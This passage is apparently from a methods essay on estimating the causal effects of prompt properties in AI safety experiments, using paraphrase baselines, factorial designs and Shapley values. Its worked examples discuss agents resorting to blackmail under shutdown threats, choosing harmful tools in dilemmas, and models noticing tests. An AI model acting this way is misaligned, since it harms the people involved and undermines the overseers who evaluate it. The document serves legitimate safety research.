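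Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, varying whether it was labelled a democracy, and asked about ten of its background attributes. These questions served as placebo tests. If the label changed only the intended belief, the answers should have been the same in both versions. With the basic scenario, all ten answers differed. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States.

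They also compared three ways of preventing such inferences. Telling people that the scenario was general had little effect. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those attributes and closely related ones, but people still drew different conclusions about region, religion and wealth. The most successful design made the type of government depend on chance. Respondents read that an officer had shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived or died, and if he died, the army took power. Since luck had decided the outcome, respondents could infer little from it about the country's other attributes, and most of the differences shrank considerably. People were less willing to attack a democracy under every design, which was the main finding, so a failure of information equivalence does not always mean that the original conclusion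 was wrong.

A language model learns from text in which shutdowns, hostile managers and tight deadlines often appear together, so when an edit adds one of them to a prompt, the model may well infer the others. An experimenter could test this by giving fresh copies of the model each version of the prompt and asking about things the edit was not supposed to change, such as whether the manager dislikes the agent or whether the company is real. Different answers would show that the edit had changed more than intended, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that it had not, since what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what influences its actions. The experimenter could also make the shutdown random, for example by having the company choose one of ten identical agents by lottery.

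Even the result of a lottery can carry information. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues told employees of an imaginary firm that they had won or lost a draw for free childcare. Winners and losers still differed in some of their beliefs about the firm, possibly because losers inferred that there were few places and winners that there were many. Adding background details has a different drawback, because too many make a scenario implausible. This could be a serious problem with language models, which may recognise an implausible scenario as a test.

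### Properties made up of other properties

Some properties are difficult to isolate because they consist partly of the properties that accompany them. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a bundle of elements rather than a single, unchangeable trait. They describe two designs that may support causal claims about those elements. One measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, and the other compares members of the same group who differ in a changeable element. Names are convenient cues because they are closely associated with race. According to Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, and 98% of people with the surname Yoder are white.

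A cue still leads people to make other inferences when one detail is specified. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment on support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya, adding an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker. This made respondents' other beliefs about the two applicants more similar, but their beliefs about the applicant's childhood circumstances and the chance that she would have another child still differed.

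*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that specifying the other things an edit changes is often a mistake. Suppose a study of how a defendant's race affects prosecutors' decisions adjusts for criminal record and social class. If perceiving a defendant as Black partly consists of forming beliefs about record and class, the adjustment removes part of the treatment whose effect the study is trying to measure. Researchers therefore need a theory of what race is before they can decide what to hold constant. Statistical methods can't supply this theory, or the view of what fair treatment requires that researchers also need if they want to measure discrimination.

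In safety experiments, one property can be a necessary part of another. A threat of shutdown, for example, requires someone able to carry it out and a consequence for the agent. Deleting the consequence turns the threat into something else, so no prompt can show the effect of a threat without a consequence. Threats often include a deadline too, but they don't need one, so an experimenter can separate the two properties by deleting the deadline.

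### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues propose measuring how much of an edit's effect could come from changes in wording by comparing it with the effect of a baseline edit of about the same size, usually a paraphrase. If changing a patient's gender alters a model's answers no more than rewording the question does, the result is little evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

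One paper's opening example uses 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, after removing questions where gender mattered clinically. It tests two models trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. That difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of a substantial gender bias. The 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant, but much smaller than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

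The size of the baseline edit matters because models change more of their answers when more of the text is reworded. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.2, write a paraphrase that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the edit under study. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If every attempt missed, they kept the closest one that did not exceed the target.

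The main test compares the two changes prompt by prompt. For original prompt p_i, edited prompt p_i′ and paraphrase p_i″, they compute

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″),

where d is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. The null hypothesis is that the mean of Δ is zero or less, meaning that the edit moves the probabilities no more than the paraphrase does. The test statistic is

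t = mean(Δ) / (s/√N),

where s is the standard deviation of the N differences. Pairing removes some of the noise, because a question on which the model is easily swayed will tend to have large values for both distances.

One of their two choices for d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For answer distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

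summed over the possible answers k. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the divergence is about 0.02. A simple count of changed answers would miss this shift, because "yes" is still the more likely answer. In simulations, the divergence detected moderate effects that such counts usually missed.

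### Which effects survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases. Its creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language ("really", exclamations). Two Llama models answered three yes/no questions about each case, and the researchers measured the changes in five ways, for a total of 120 tests.

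Five of the 120 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender. They are different measurements of the same edit on two of the questions, so they are not independent. They may also be slightly biased towards finding an effect, because the colourful edits often rewrote so much of the text that GPT-5.2 could not produce a paraphrase of matching size.

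Most of the effects that disappeared were larger than sampling noise. In a separate analysis, the researchers drew ten answers to each prompt and tested whether the edited prompts gave different answers from the originals. The answers differed for 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but only two of those 14 also passed the comparison with paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, an experimenter who compared only edited and original prompts, with enough samples, would have reported many effects that might come from rewording alone.

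A test this strict might reject everything, so Yang and colleagues also tried it where they expected a clear effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older had almost no detectable effect on answers to the same question.

The method also detected a small gender bias in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen models read 4,472 biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The researchers expected a female version of a biography to make "professor" less likely, so they estimated the direction of the change as well as its size:

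y_i(swapped) − y_i(baseline) = β × s_i + error.

Here y is the model's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse", and s is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models and extremely unlikely to be due to chance. This consistent bias seldom changed the answer on this task, because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 across biographies. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

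### What a null result leaves open

An edit may have an effect of its own even if it appears to change the results no more than a paraphrase does. In the smaller model's MedQA results, the excess over the paraphrase baseline was 0.8 points with a one-sided p-value of 0.272, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +3 points, so the true excess could be several times the estimate. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 cases each. Paraphrases can also change the meaning, especially in medicine, where a small difference in emphasis may matter. Yang and colleagues note that this makes the baseline too high and the test too strict.

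The distance d measures how much the answers changed, but not in which direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises an agent's blackmail rate by 10 points in half of the scenarios and lowers it by 10 points in the other half, while a threat raises it by 10 points in all of them. The two edits would have similar values of d, although only the threat increases blackmail overall.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as whether to approve a request, by changing the race, gender or age of the person described. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. The tests did not distinguish the effects of any of the 14 demographic changes from those of paraphrasing. But unlike the Bias-in-Bios analysis, these tests did not look for a consistent direction, so they cannot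 rule out that the changes in race shifted decisions systematically. Researchers studying unsafe behaviour usually care about whether it becomes more common, so the directional test suits them better.

A positive result also needs care, because a paraphrase controls for wording but not for inferences. It is meant to preserve meaning, so it should not change what the reader concludes about the background. If a shutdown threat increases blackmail much more than a paraphrase does, new wording alone is unlikely to be the cause. But the agent might still be responding to the deadline, to a manager it now takes to be hostile, or to signs that the scene is staged. Even a perfect paraphrase baseline would not rule out any of the four explanations in the two-prompt example.

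### Using a baseline with agents

Yang and colleagues tested medical questions, biographies and yes/no decisions, not agents. Their preferred measures need the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, which are not meaningful when an agent writes freely over many steps, and which some companies do not release. An experimenter would have to use behaviour rates instead. This is possible because the comparison with a baseline is simple when the direction matters. If r₀ is the rate for the original prompt, r_e for the edited one and r_b for the baseline edit, then

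(r_e − r₀) − (r_b − r₀) = r_e − r_b.

Subtracting the change caused by paraphrasing from the change caused by the edit cancels out the original prompt's rate, so the paraphrased prompts serve as the control group. Several paraphrases are better than one because their spread shows how far rewording alone can move the rate. Suppose ten paraphrases of the prompt without a threat give blackmail rates between 12% and 31%. A rate of 60% with the threat would then be hard to attribute to rewording, but a rate of 33% could still be due to rewording, and running more rollouts would not rule that out.

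The neutral sentence in Anthropic's re-runs of its research model was a simple version of this control in a real case of unsafe agent behaviour. The model backed off in 5.5% of re-runs with the untouched transcript and 14% with the neutral sentence. An edit that made it back off in 15% of re-runs would have nearly tripled the untouched rate, but would have been only one percentage point above the rate for the neutral sentence. Testing one neutral sentence doesn't show how much the rate varies among neutral sentences, which matters most for effects of that size.

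### Averaging over many versions

If no single wording can isolate a property, researchers can use many. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give results for effects defined by a distribution of versions chosen in advance. For a threat worded in several ways, the average effect is

Σ π_k r(threat, k) − r(no threat),

where π_k is the weight given to version k and the weights add up to 1. With the earlier rates of 60% for the email, 45% for the calendar entry and 25% for the log file, equal weights give an effect of about 23 points. If 80% of the threats that matter arrive by email and the rest are split equally, the effect is 35 points. Both figures are correct answers to different questions, so the researcher should choose the weights before seeing the results and report the rate for each version as well.

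Averaging over many versions removes the effect of side changes only if those changes vary between versions and have no consistent direction. If every version of the threat also includes a deadline, averaging a hundred versions will not remove the deadline's effect. The versions should therefore deliberately vary the features that may accompany the threat. For instance, some threats should come from a friendly manager or leave plenty of time, and some prompts without threats should include deadlines.

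When only one version of an edit is available, a researcher can ask how much its effect would have to differ from those of other versions to overturn the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for the assumption that a treatment has no hidden versions. In the blackmail example, part of a 40-point effect would remain even if side changes contributed up to 39 points, but the variation seen among ordinary paraphrases might account for all of an 8-point effect.

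### Finding the property in a collection of texts

Researchers who study how texts influence people go further and treat the property as latent, which means they infer it from the text because they cannot observe it directly. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, explain why comparing whole texts is not enough. A university that wants to attract students to its courses would learn more from finding which features of a description raise enrolment than from comparing two exact descriptions, because almost no description is used twice and no one would give every course the same one. Wibisono and Wang credit Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer, among others, with methods that discover interpretable groups of treatments in a collection of documents.

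*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong, Grimmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a general framework that uses a codebook function g to reduce each text to a few categories or numbers. For a candidate's biography, g might record only whether the person is a lawyer. An experimenter can then show different biographies to different people and compare the responses of those who read about lawyers with the rest. Researchers don't need to know in advance which properties matter, because a computer can help find g by looking for patterns in the texts.

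Discovering g creates two statistical problems. If researchers choose the categories after seeing how people responded, they can mistake chance patterns for effects. The categories also then depend on everyone's treatments and responses, so changing what one person read could change how the analysis classifies the text another person read. Egami and colleagues solve both problems by using one part of the data to find g and another to estimate the effects. Similarly, a fresh batch of rollouts gives a fair test of edits chosen using an earlier batch.

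Egami and colleagues warn of a separate problem, which is that researchers are tempted to give a broad name to a narrow measure. If g detects only the word "shutdown", its effect is not necessarily the effect of a threat. Even with an accurate label, the effect of threats may be hard to separate from that of deadlines, because scenarios with threats may also contain more deadlines. Randomly choosing which scenario to run balances everything outside the text, but it does not make properties within the text independent of each other.

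### Adjusting for the rest of the text

When other features change along with the intended one, statisticians usually compare cases that are alike in every other respect. For text, they can try to summarise everything else as an embedding and adjust for it. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, using texts designed for experiments on human readers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, to find one related to a concept such as civility, then strengthen that feature while the model writes. The resulting texts differ in the intended feature, but the intervention is "rarely 'surgical'" and tends to change related features too, so the texts are not true counterfactuals.

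Adjusting for a full embedding of these texts fails for an instructive reason. The embedding also encodes the treatment, so a good one can perfectly predict which texts received it. No treated text then has an untreated counterpart with a similar embedding. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. For a treatment T and the variables X used for adjustment, it requires

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1

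for every value x that occurs. In words, each kind of text must have some chance of appearing both with and without the property.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show how quickly overlap disappears as an embedding becomes more informative. Let e be the probability of treatment given the embedding, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from it. For any margin α between 0 and ½,

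P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R/α.

If a classifier can recognise the treated texts with only 1% error, then R is at most 0.01, so with α = 0.1, at most 10% of texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of treatment. The other 90% or more have few or no close counterparts, and any estimate for them relies on extrapolation. A weaker embedding would restore overlap but might leave out something that also affects the outcome.

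Feldman and colleagues measure how strongly each text expresses the target feature, remove that information from the embedding, and then adjust for what remains. In simulations based on real texts, this gave much better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding. In the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!", they blank out "loved" and "hated" but keep "book" and "movie", since the product itself may affect sales.

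They warn against erasing every trace of the treatment from an embedding, because any confounder also helps to predict the treatment and would be erased too. The warning seems relevant to Feldman and colleagues' method as well. Suppose civil comments are also longer. Removing everything associated with civility will also remove the average difference in length, and the estimated effect of civility may then include the effect of length. Masking words avoids this problem, but it works best for properties defined by a known list of words. No such list covers threats of shutdown, which can be made politely, indirectly or in a calendar entry.

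The original two-prompt experiment also lacks overlap, so no adjustment can fix it. The chance that a prompt contains a threat is 100% if it has a deadline and 0% if it does not, so the experiment cannot compare prompts with and without a threat while holding the deadline fixed. Someone studying old product reviews may be unable to fill a gap like this, but an experimenter with access to the model can write and run the missing prompts. If no coherent prompt could fill a gap because one property is part of the other, the experimenter can still measure the combined effect of the two properties and should report it as a combined effect.

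## When several properties act together

Suppose now that the researchers can vary each property separately, and have run all four versions of a prompt with two properties. As before, r(a, b) is the behaviour rate, with 1 for a property that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The main effect of the first property is the average of its effects without and with the second:

main effect = ½[r(1,0) − r(0,0)] + ½[r(1,1) − r(0,1)].

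The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

interaction = [r(1,1) − r(0,1)] − [r(1,0) − r(0,0)].

In the earlier example, Model A resorted to blackmail only when the prompt contained both the shutdown message and the instruction to protect the project, while either one was enough for Model B. Each property has a main effect of 40 percentage points in both models, but the interaction is +80 in Model A and −80 in Model B, so only the interaction distinguishes them. Deleting one property at a time from Model B's full prompt misses both causes because it never tests a prompt with both removed.

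Measuring an interaction takes more rollouts than measuring a main effect. If the four versions have similar rates and equal numbers of rollouts, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so measuring it to the same precision takes four times as many rollouts.

### The funding-email experiment

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, March 2026), the study of misbehaving agents mentioned earlier, describes an experiment in which one cause hid another. The researchers asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to improve an email pitching a company in Myanmar to investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that the company's largest client, a government security agency, was using its product to track members of an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of rollouts. In most of the others, it improved the pitch without mentioning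 the abuses.

Disclosure may well have been right, so the experiment tests the method and is not evidence that the model is harmful. The model never blew the whistle when the legal review contained only mundane material, which confirms that the behaviour depended on the surveillance. In fewer than 10% of rollouts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Singh and colleagues excluded these, which probably made little difference because disclosure was about as common in them as in the rest.

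They then made one change at a time to the original scenario.

| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| none | 65% |
| the client tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| no sentence saying the workflow is automated and its logs rarely reviewed | 51% |
| the review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| the review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| the prompt states that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
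| the company is in Sweden, not Myanmar | 59% |

Removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect, but the model still disclosed in 35% of rollouts. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. From this table alone, the country seems to have a minor influence at most. The researchers tested the country again in a reduced version of the scenario without the ethical and legal triggers, both with and without a line saying that the company's investor materials did not identify the client. They call this line the misrepresentation cue.

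| Scenario | Myanmar | Sweden | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 65% | 59% | 6 | 0.26 |
| reduced, with the cue | 18% | 13% | 5 | 0.38 |
| reduced, without the cue | 19% | 3% | 16 | 2.03 |

The two reduced rows form a complete two-by-two design. The main effects are 10.5 points for the country and 4.5 for the cue, and the interaction is −11. The Myanmar setting and the cue each mask the other's effect. Deleting the cue barely changes the disclosure rate when the company is in Myanmar (18% to 19%) but removes most of the disclosures when it is in Sweden (13% to 3%). An experimenter who started from the reduced Myanmar prompt and made only one change at a time would find a small effect of country and almost none of the cue, although the two changes together lower the rate by 15 points.

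Singh and colleagues conclude that the country matters only when the model no longer has misrepresentation as a reason to disclose. The four rates fit this conclusion, but "Myanmar" itself combines several properties. The model associates the country with human rights abuses, so the name may reintroduce some of the ethical content that the researchers had removed.

### Checking the interaction on another scale

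Effects measured in percentage points are hard to compare across different starting rates, because a rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. An edit that pushes a model equally hard in two scenarios can therefore move the rate by different amounts. Log-odds avoid those limits. For a rate p, the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Moving the company to Sweden lowers them by

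ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.26

in the original scenario, and by 0.38 and 2.03 in the reduced ones. If the effect without the cue had been the same 0.38 as with it, the Swedish rate would have been about 14%, not 3%. The interaction is therefore not an artefact of the percentage scale.

The 11-point interaction could still be partly due to chance. With 100 rollouts of each prompt, its 95% interval would run from about −2 to +24 points. On the log-odds scale, the interval would just exclude zero, but it would depend heavily on three disclosures in one of the four cells. About 200 rollouts per prompt would be enough to exclude zero on both scales.

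Log-odds cannot measure every interaction. The sentence about the automated workflow raised disclosure from 51% to 65% when the legal review described surveillance, and left it at 0% when the review was mundane. The interaction is 14 percentage points, but it cannot be calculated in log-odds because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Singh and colleagues call the sentence an enabling factor, meaning that it makes the model more likely to act on a concern but does not create the concern. The four rates support this description regardless of the scale used.

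The effect of a reassuring legal statement also varied with the scenario. Besides the original scenario, the researchers wrote one about displacing people to build infrastructure and another about finding new nicotine users among young adults. A general statement that everything was lawful lowered disclosure from 62% to 33% in the displacement scenario, while legal statements lowered it by at most 9 percentage points in the nicotine scenario. Citing specific laws in the displacement scenario lowered disclosure only to 46%, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why this had less effect than the general statement.

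### Stated motives and measured effects

In one version, Singh and colleagues also had the model attach a note justifying each change to the email, and another model graded which motives the notes mentioned. Nearly all the notes from rollouts with disclosure mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law, while 84% mentioned ethical concerns. But removing the ethical content had lowered disclosure by 30 points, while the edits about investors and the law had lowered it by only about 10 points each. The researchers infer that the model overstates motives that sound like obligations.

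Masking is another possible explanation. If protecting investors and obeying the law are each enough to prompt disclosure, removing only one will have little effect, even though both are real motives. Small effects from single edits are therefore weak evidence that a stated motive is false. A better test would remove both reasons while leaving the ethical content in place.

When the model had to rank a list of motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the effects of the edits. The notes also helped to check the main edit, which replaced people with vehicles. After that edit, the notes no longer mentioned human rights, but 26% still contained some ethical reason, so the edit had removed most of the ethical concern but not all of it.

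The recipient of the email mattered too. With the surveillance unchanged, the model disclosed in 88% of emails to the board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering an acquisition. The rates were lower for a reporter (29%), a regulator (23%), an internal newsletter (16%) and landlords (11%). Singh and colleagues argue that the model was protecting people who might make a costly decision without the facts. In 70 rollouts where it had disclosed to investors, they asked it whether its reason was protecting the recipient, holding the company to account, or "other". It chose protecting the recipient every time.

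A concern for investors seems to conflict with the finding that ethical content matters most. Both could be true if content and recipient interact, so that the abuses lead the model to disclose mainly when the reader has something at stake. An experiment could test this by varying both, with emails to the board and to landlords, each about either people or vehicles. However, changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose, and a landlord might seem an odd person to tell whatever the model's motive.

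### Effects that reverse with the baseline

The country's effect in the funding-email experiment changed in size but not in direction, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found effects that changed direction in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. They placed agents in dilemmas, such as a fund manager that must report a loss even though doing so will trigger a memory wipe. Each agent had three compliant tools and three harmful ones, and the misalignment rate was the share of runs that ended with the final harmful tool.

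Two experiments on one model, Qwen3-235B, each varied one factor at a time from a fixed baseline. In the main experiment, the simulated environment warned the agent about a harmful action but let it proceed, while in the preliminary one it blocked the action. The stated baselines were otherwise the same, with high stakes, an explicit goal and no mention of ethics or liability.

| Change from the baseline | Warnings only (baseline 70.3%) | Harmful actions blocked (baseline 79.7%) |
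|---|---|---|
| low stakes | +17.9 | −11.3 |
| utilitarian instructions | +28.4 | −22.9 |
| instructions to act virtuously | +22.6 | −9.8 |
| instructions to follow rules | −4.7 | −7.8 |
| implicit goal | −26.1 | −18.0 |
| agent held liable | −12.7 | −16.9 |
| user held liable | +6.6 | +8.5 |

Running only the main experiment would make utilitarian instructions look dangerous, while running only the preliminary one would make them look protective. This reversal would appear on either scale, because any increase in percentage points is also an increase in log-odds. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighing benefits against drawbacks favours compliance when harmful actions fail, but justifies breaking rules when they succeed. The wording may also contribute, because the utilitarian text allows "flexibility in rule enforcement", while the text on virtue includes praise for loyalty and obedience.

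The difference in feedback may not explain the reversal. Both experiments included the same two feedback conditions. With harmful actions blocked, the misalignment rate was 64.1% in the main experiment and 79.7% in the preliminary one. With warnings only, it was 70.3% and 90.8%. Gaps of 16 and 20 points between nominally identical conditions suggest that something else differed between the experiments. The measured effects depended on the baseline, but these results don't establish which part of the baseline was responsible. Identifying it would require testing every combination of feedback and ethical instructions in a single experiment.

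### Running every combination

A full factorial design does this for any number of properties. *The 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) defines it as all combinations of two versions of each of k variables, so testing k properties takes 2ᵏ prompts. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to five properties. The system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could include any of four kinds of pressure: commands to obey, insults, conditional approval, and a demand to accept the user's version of reality. The study combined the resulting 32 prompts with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions.

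They summarised the results with a logistic regression,

log-odds of the behaviour = β₀ + β_S S + Σ β_k D_k + Σ β_Sk S D_k,

where S stands for the system prompt and D₁ to D₄ for the kinds of pressure, each coded −1 or +1. Switching a property from −1 to +1 moves the log-odds by twice its β, on average over the other properties. The last sum measures whether each kind of pressure has a different effect under the two system prompts. The regression has no terms for interactions between two kinds of pressure, so it could not reveal that insults and commands back each other up, although the 32 prompts contain the information needed to test it.

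A full factorial uses every rollout to measure every main effect. With 100 rollouts of each of 32 prompts, each main effect compares 1,600 rollouts with 1,600 others. Changing one property at a time compares only 100 rollouts with 100 others.

### What a fraction of the combinations leaves confounded

The number of prompts doubles with each added property, so experimenters often run only a carefully chosen fraction of them. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the method. Experimenters code each property as −1 when absent and +1 when present, write a full design for some of the properties, and set each remaining property by multiplying earlier columns. For example, with a threat (T), a deadline (D) and a hostile manager (M), they could set M = T × D. Suppose the agent blackmails someone in 80% of rollouts when it faces both a threat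 and a deadline, and never otherwise, whether or not the manager is hostile.

| T | D | M = T × D | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 80% |

The average rate is 40% in the two prompts with a hostile manager and 0% in the two without, so hostility appears to raise blackmail by 40 points. Threats and deadlines also appear to have effects of 40 points each. The experimenter cannot tell the effect of hostility from the interaction between threat and deadline, because the same comparison measures both. Statisticians call the two effects aliased, or confounded.

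*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) sets out the usual classification of fractional designs by what they confound. A resolution III design, like the one above, confounds at least one main effect with an interaction between two properties. A resolution IV design separates main effects from these two-way interactions but confounds some of the interactions with each other. A resolution V design confounds main effects and two-way interactions only with interactions among three or more properties. Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025) gives a resolution IV example in which eight runs cover four factors, A to D, but the interaction of A with B is confounded with that of C with D.

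According to *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024), the skill is in confounding effects thought to be important with effects thought to be negligible. In studies of unsafe behaviour, it is risky to treat two-way interactions as negligible, because masking between two causes is itself a two-way interaction. In the reduced funding-email scenario, the interaction was about as large as the larger main effect. Resolution III designs are still useful for a first look at many properties. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, describe one family that needs few runs. Engineers and biologists use it to pick out a few key factors for further experiments, and one of its designs covers up to 11 properties in 12 prompts.

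### Averaging over random combinations

Social scientists often have too many combinations even for a fractional factorial design. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) asked Americans to choose between imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, including religion, profession and age. There were 186,624 possible candidates, but each respondent saw only six pairs, with attributes drawn at random.

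From such data, researchers estimate the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. For a property in a prompt, it is

Σ π(a) [r(present, a) − r(absent, a)],

where a runs over the combinations of the other properties and π(a) is the weight of each combination. If every combination has equal weight, this is the ordinary main effect.

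The choice of weights can determine the result. In the reduced scenario, moving the funding-email company to Sweden has an effect of 10.5 points when the cue is present in half of the cases. The effect would be about 6 points if the cue were present in 90% of cases, and about 15 if it were present in 10%. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reviewed political science articles and found that 88% used equal weights, often without a reason. They also re-examined an experiment in which being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's support (−0.09 points). When they weighted the candidates to resemble the real Congress and separated the parties, being a woman reduced support for Republican candidates and increased it for Democratic candidates.

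An average effect near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out. For example, utilitarian instructions might make an agent safer in half of its deployments and more dangerous in the other half. Researchers should therefore report the effect in each important context alongside the average. For properties with several values, *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* offers a measure of interaction whose relative size does not depend on the choice of baseline values.

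Agents add another difficulty because their own earlier actions produce much of their context. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) applies the same kind of average to messages in a conversation, and notes that the context of each message is not assigned at random. An experimenter can randomise an agent's starting prompt, but by the tenth action, the agent's situation will depend partly on what it has already done.

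### Dividing the credit

After an incident, someone may want to know how much each property contributed. The Shapley value, from the theory of how players should share a joint payoff, gives one answer. Start from a prompt with none of the properties and add them one by one in some order, recording how much each addition changes the behaviour rate. A property's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For k properties it equals

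φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over the sets of properties that exclude property i, |S| is the number of properties in the set, and v(S) is the behaviour rate when only those properties are present.

In the reduced funding-email scenario, the model discloses 3% of the time when the prompt names Sweden and leaves out the cue. Replacing Sweden with Myanmar raises disclosure by 16 points if done before adding the cue and by 5 points if done after, so Myanmar's value is the average, 10.5 points. Adding the cue raises disclosure by 10 points with Sweden but lowers it by 1 point with Myanmar, so the cue's value is 4.5 points. The two values add up to the total increase of 15 points, from 3% to 18%. The effects of removing each property separately from the full prompt add up to only 4 points.

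Values that add up neatly to the total don't show what removing a property would do. Each property has the same value, 40, in Models A and B, although removing one would stop all the blackmail in Model A and none in Model B. Similarly, the cue's 4.5 points are not the effect of deleting it in either country. A developer deciding what to remove therefore needs the separate effects.

With two properties, Shapley values equal main effects, but with more they can differ. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses Banzhaf values, which weight every combination of the other properties equally and generally do not add up to the total change. For properties that are either present or absent, Banzhaf values are the main effects of a full factorial. They differ greatly from Shapley values when many causes are redundant. Suppose that any one of ten properties is enough to produce blackmail in 80% of rollouts.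 Each property then has a Shapley value of 8 points. Its main effect is only 80/2⁹, or about 0.16 points, because it makes a difference only when the other nine are absent.

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of properties. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for five components of the instructions and tools around a model, which gives 32 combinations. It reports 183 cases that break the rule that a component adds less when more of the others are present, and concludes that choosing components one at a time is unreliable. With more properties, researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which the properties can be added. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that exact Shapley values give two properties equal credit if they contribute equally in every combination.

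### What the designs cost

The table gives the number of rollouts each design needs with 100 rollouts per prompt.

| Design | 5 properties | 10 properties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete one at a time | 600 | 1,100 | misses causes that back each other up |
| delete one at a time, and add one at a time to a bare prompt | 1,200 | 2,200 | misses effects that appear only in between |
| resolution III screening | 800 | 1,200 | confounds main effects with two-way interactions |
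| resolution V fraction | 1,600 | 12,800 | confounds two-way interactions with more complex ones |
| full factorial | 3,200 | 102,400 | needs every combination to make sense |

A property's effect is easy to overlook when it appears only in prompts between the bare and full versions. If an agent blackmails at a rate of again 80% when at least two of four properties are present, and never otherwise, deleting any one property from the full prompt changes nothing, and neither does adding any one to the bare prompt. A full factorial, which tests every combination, would show a main effect of 30 points for each property.

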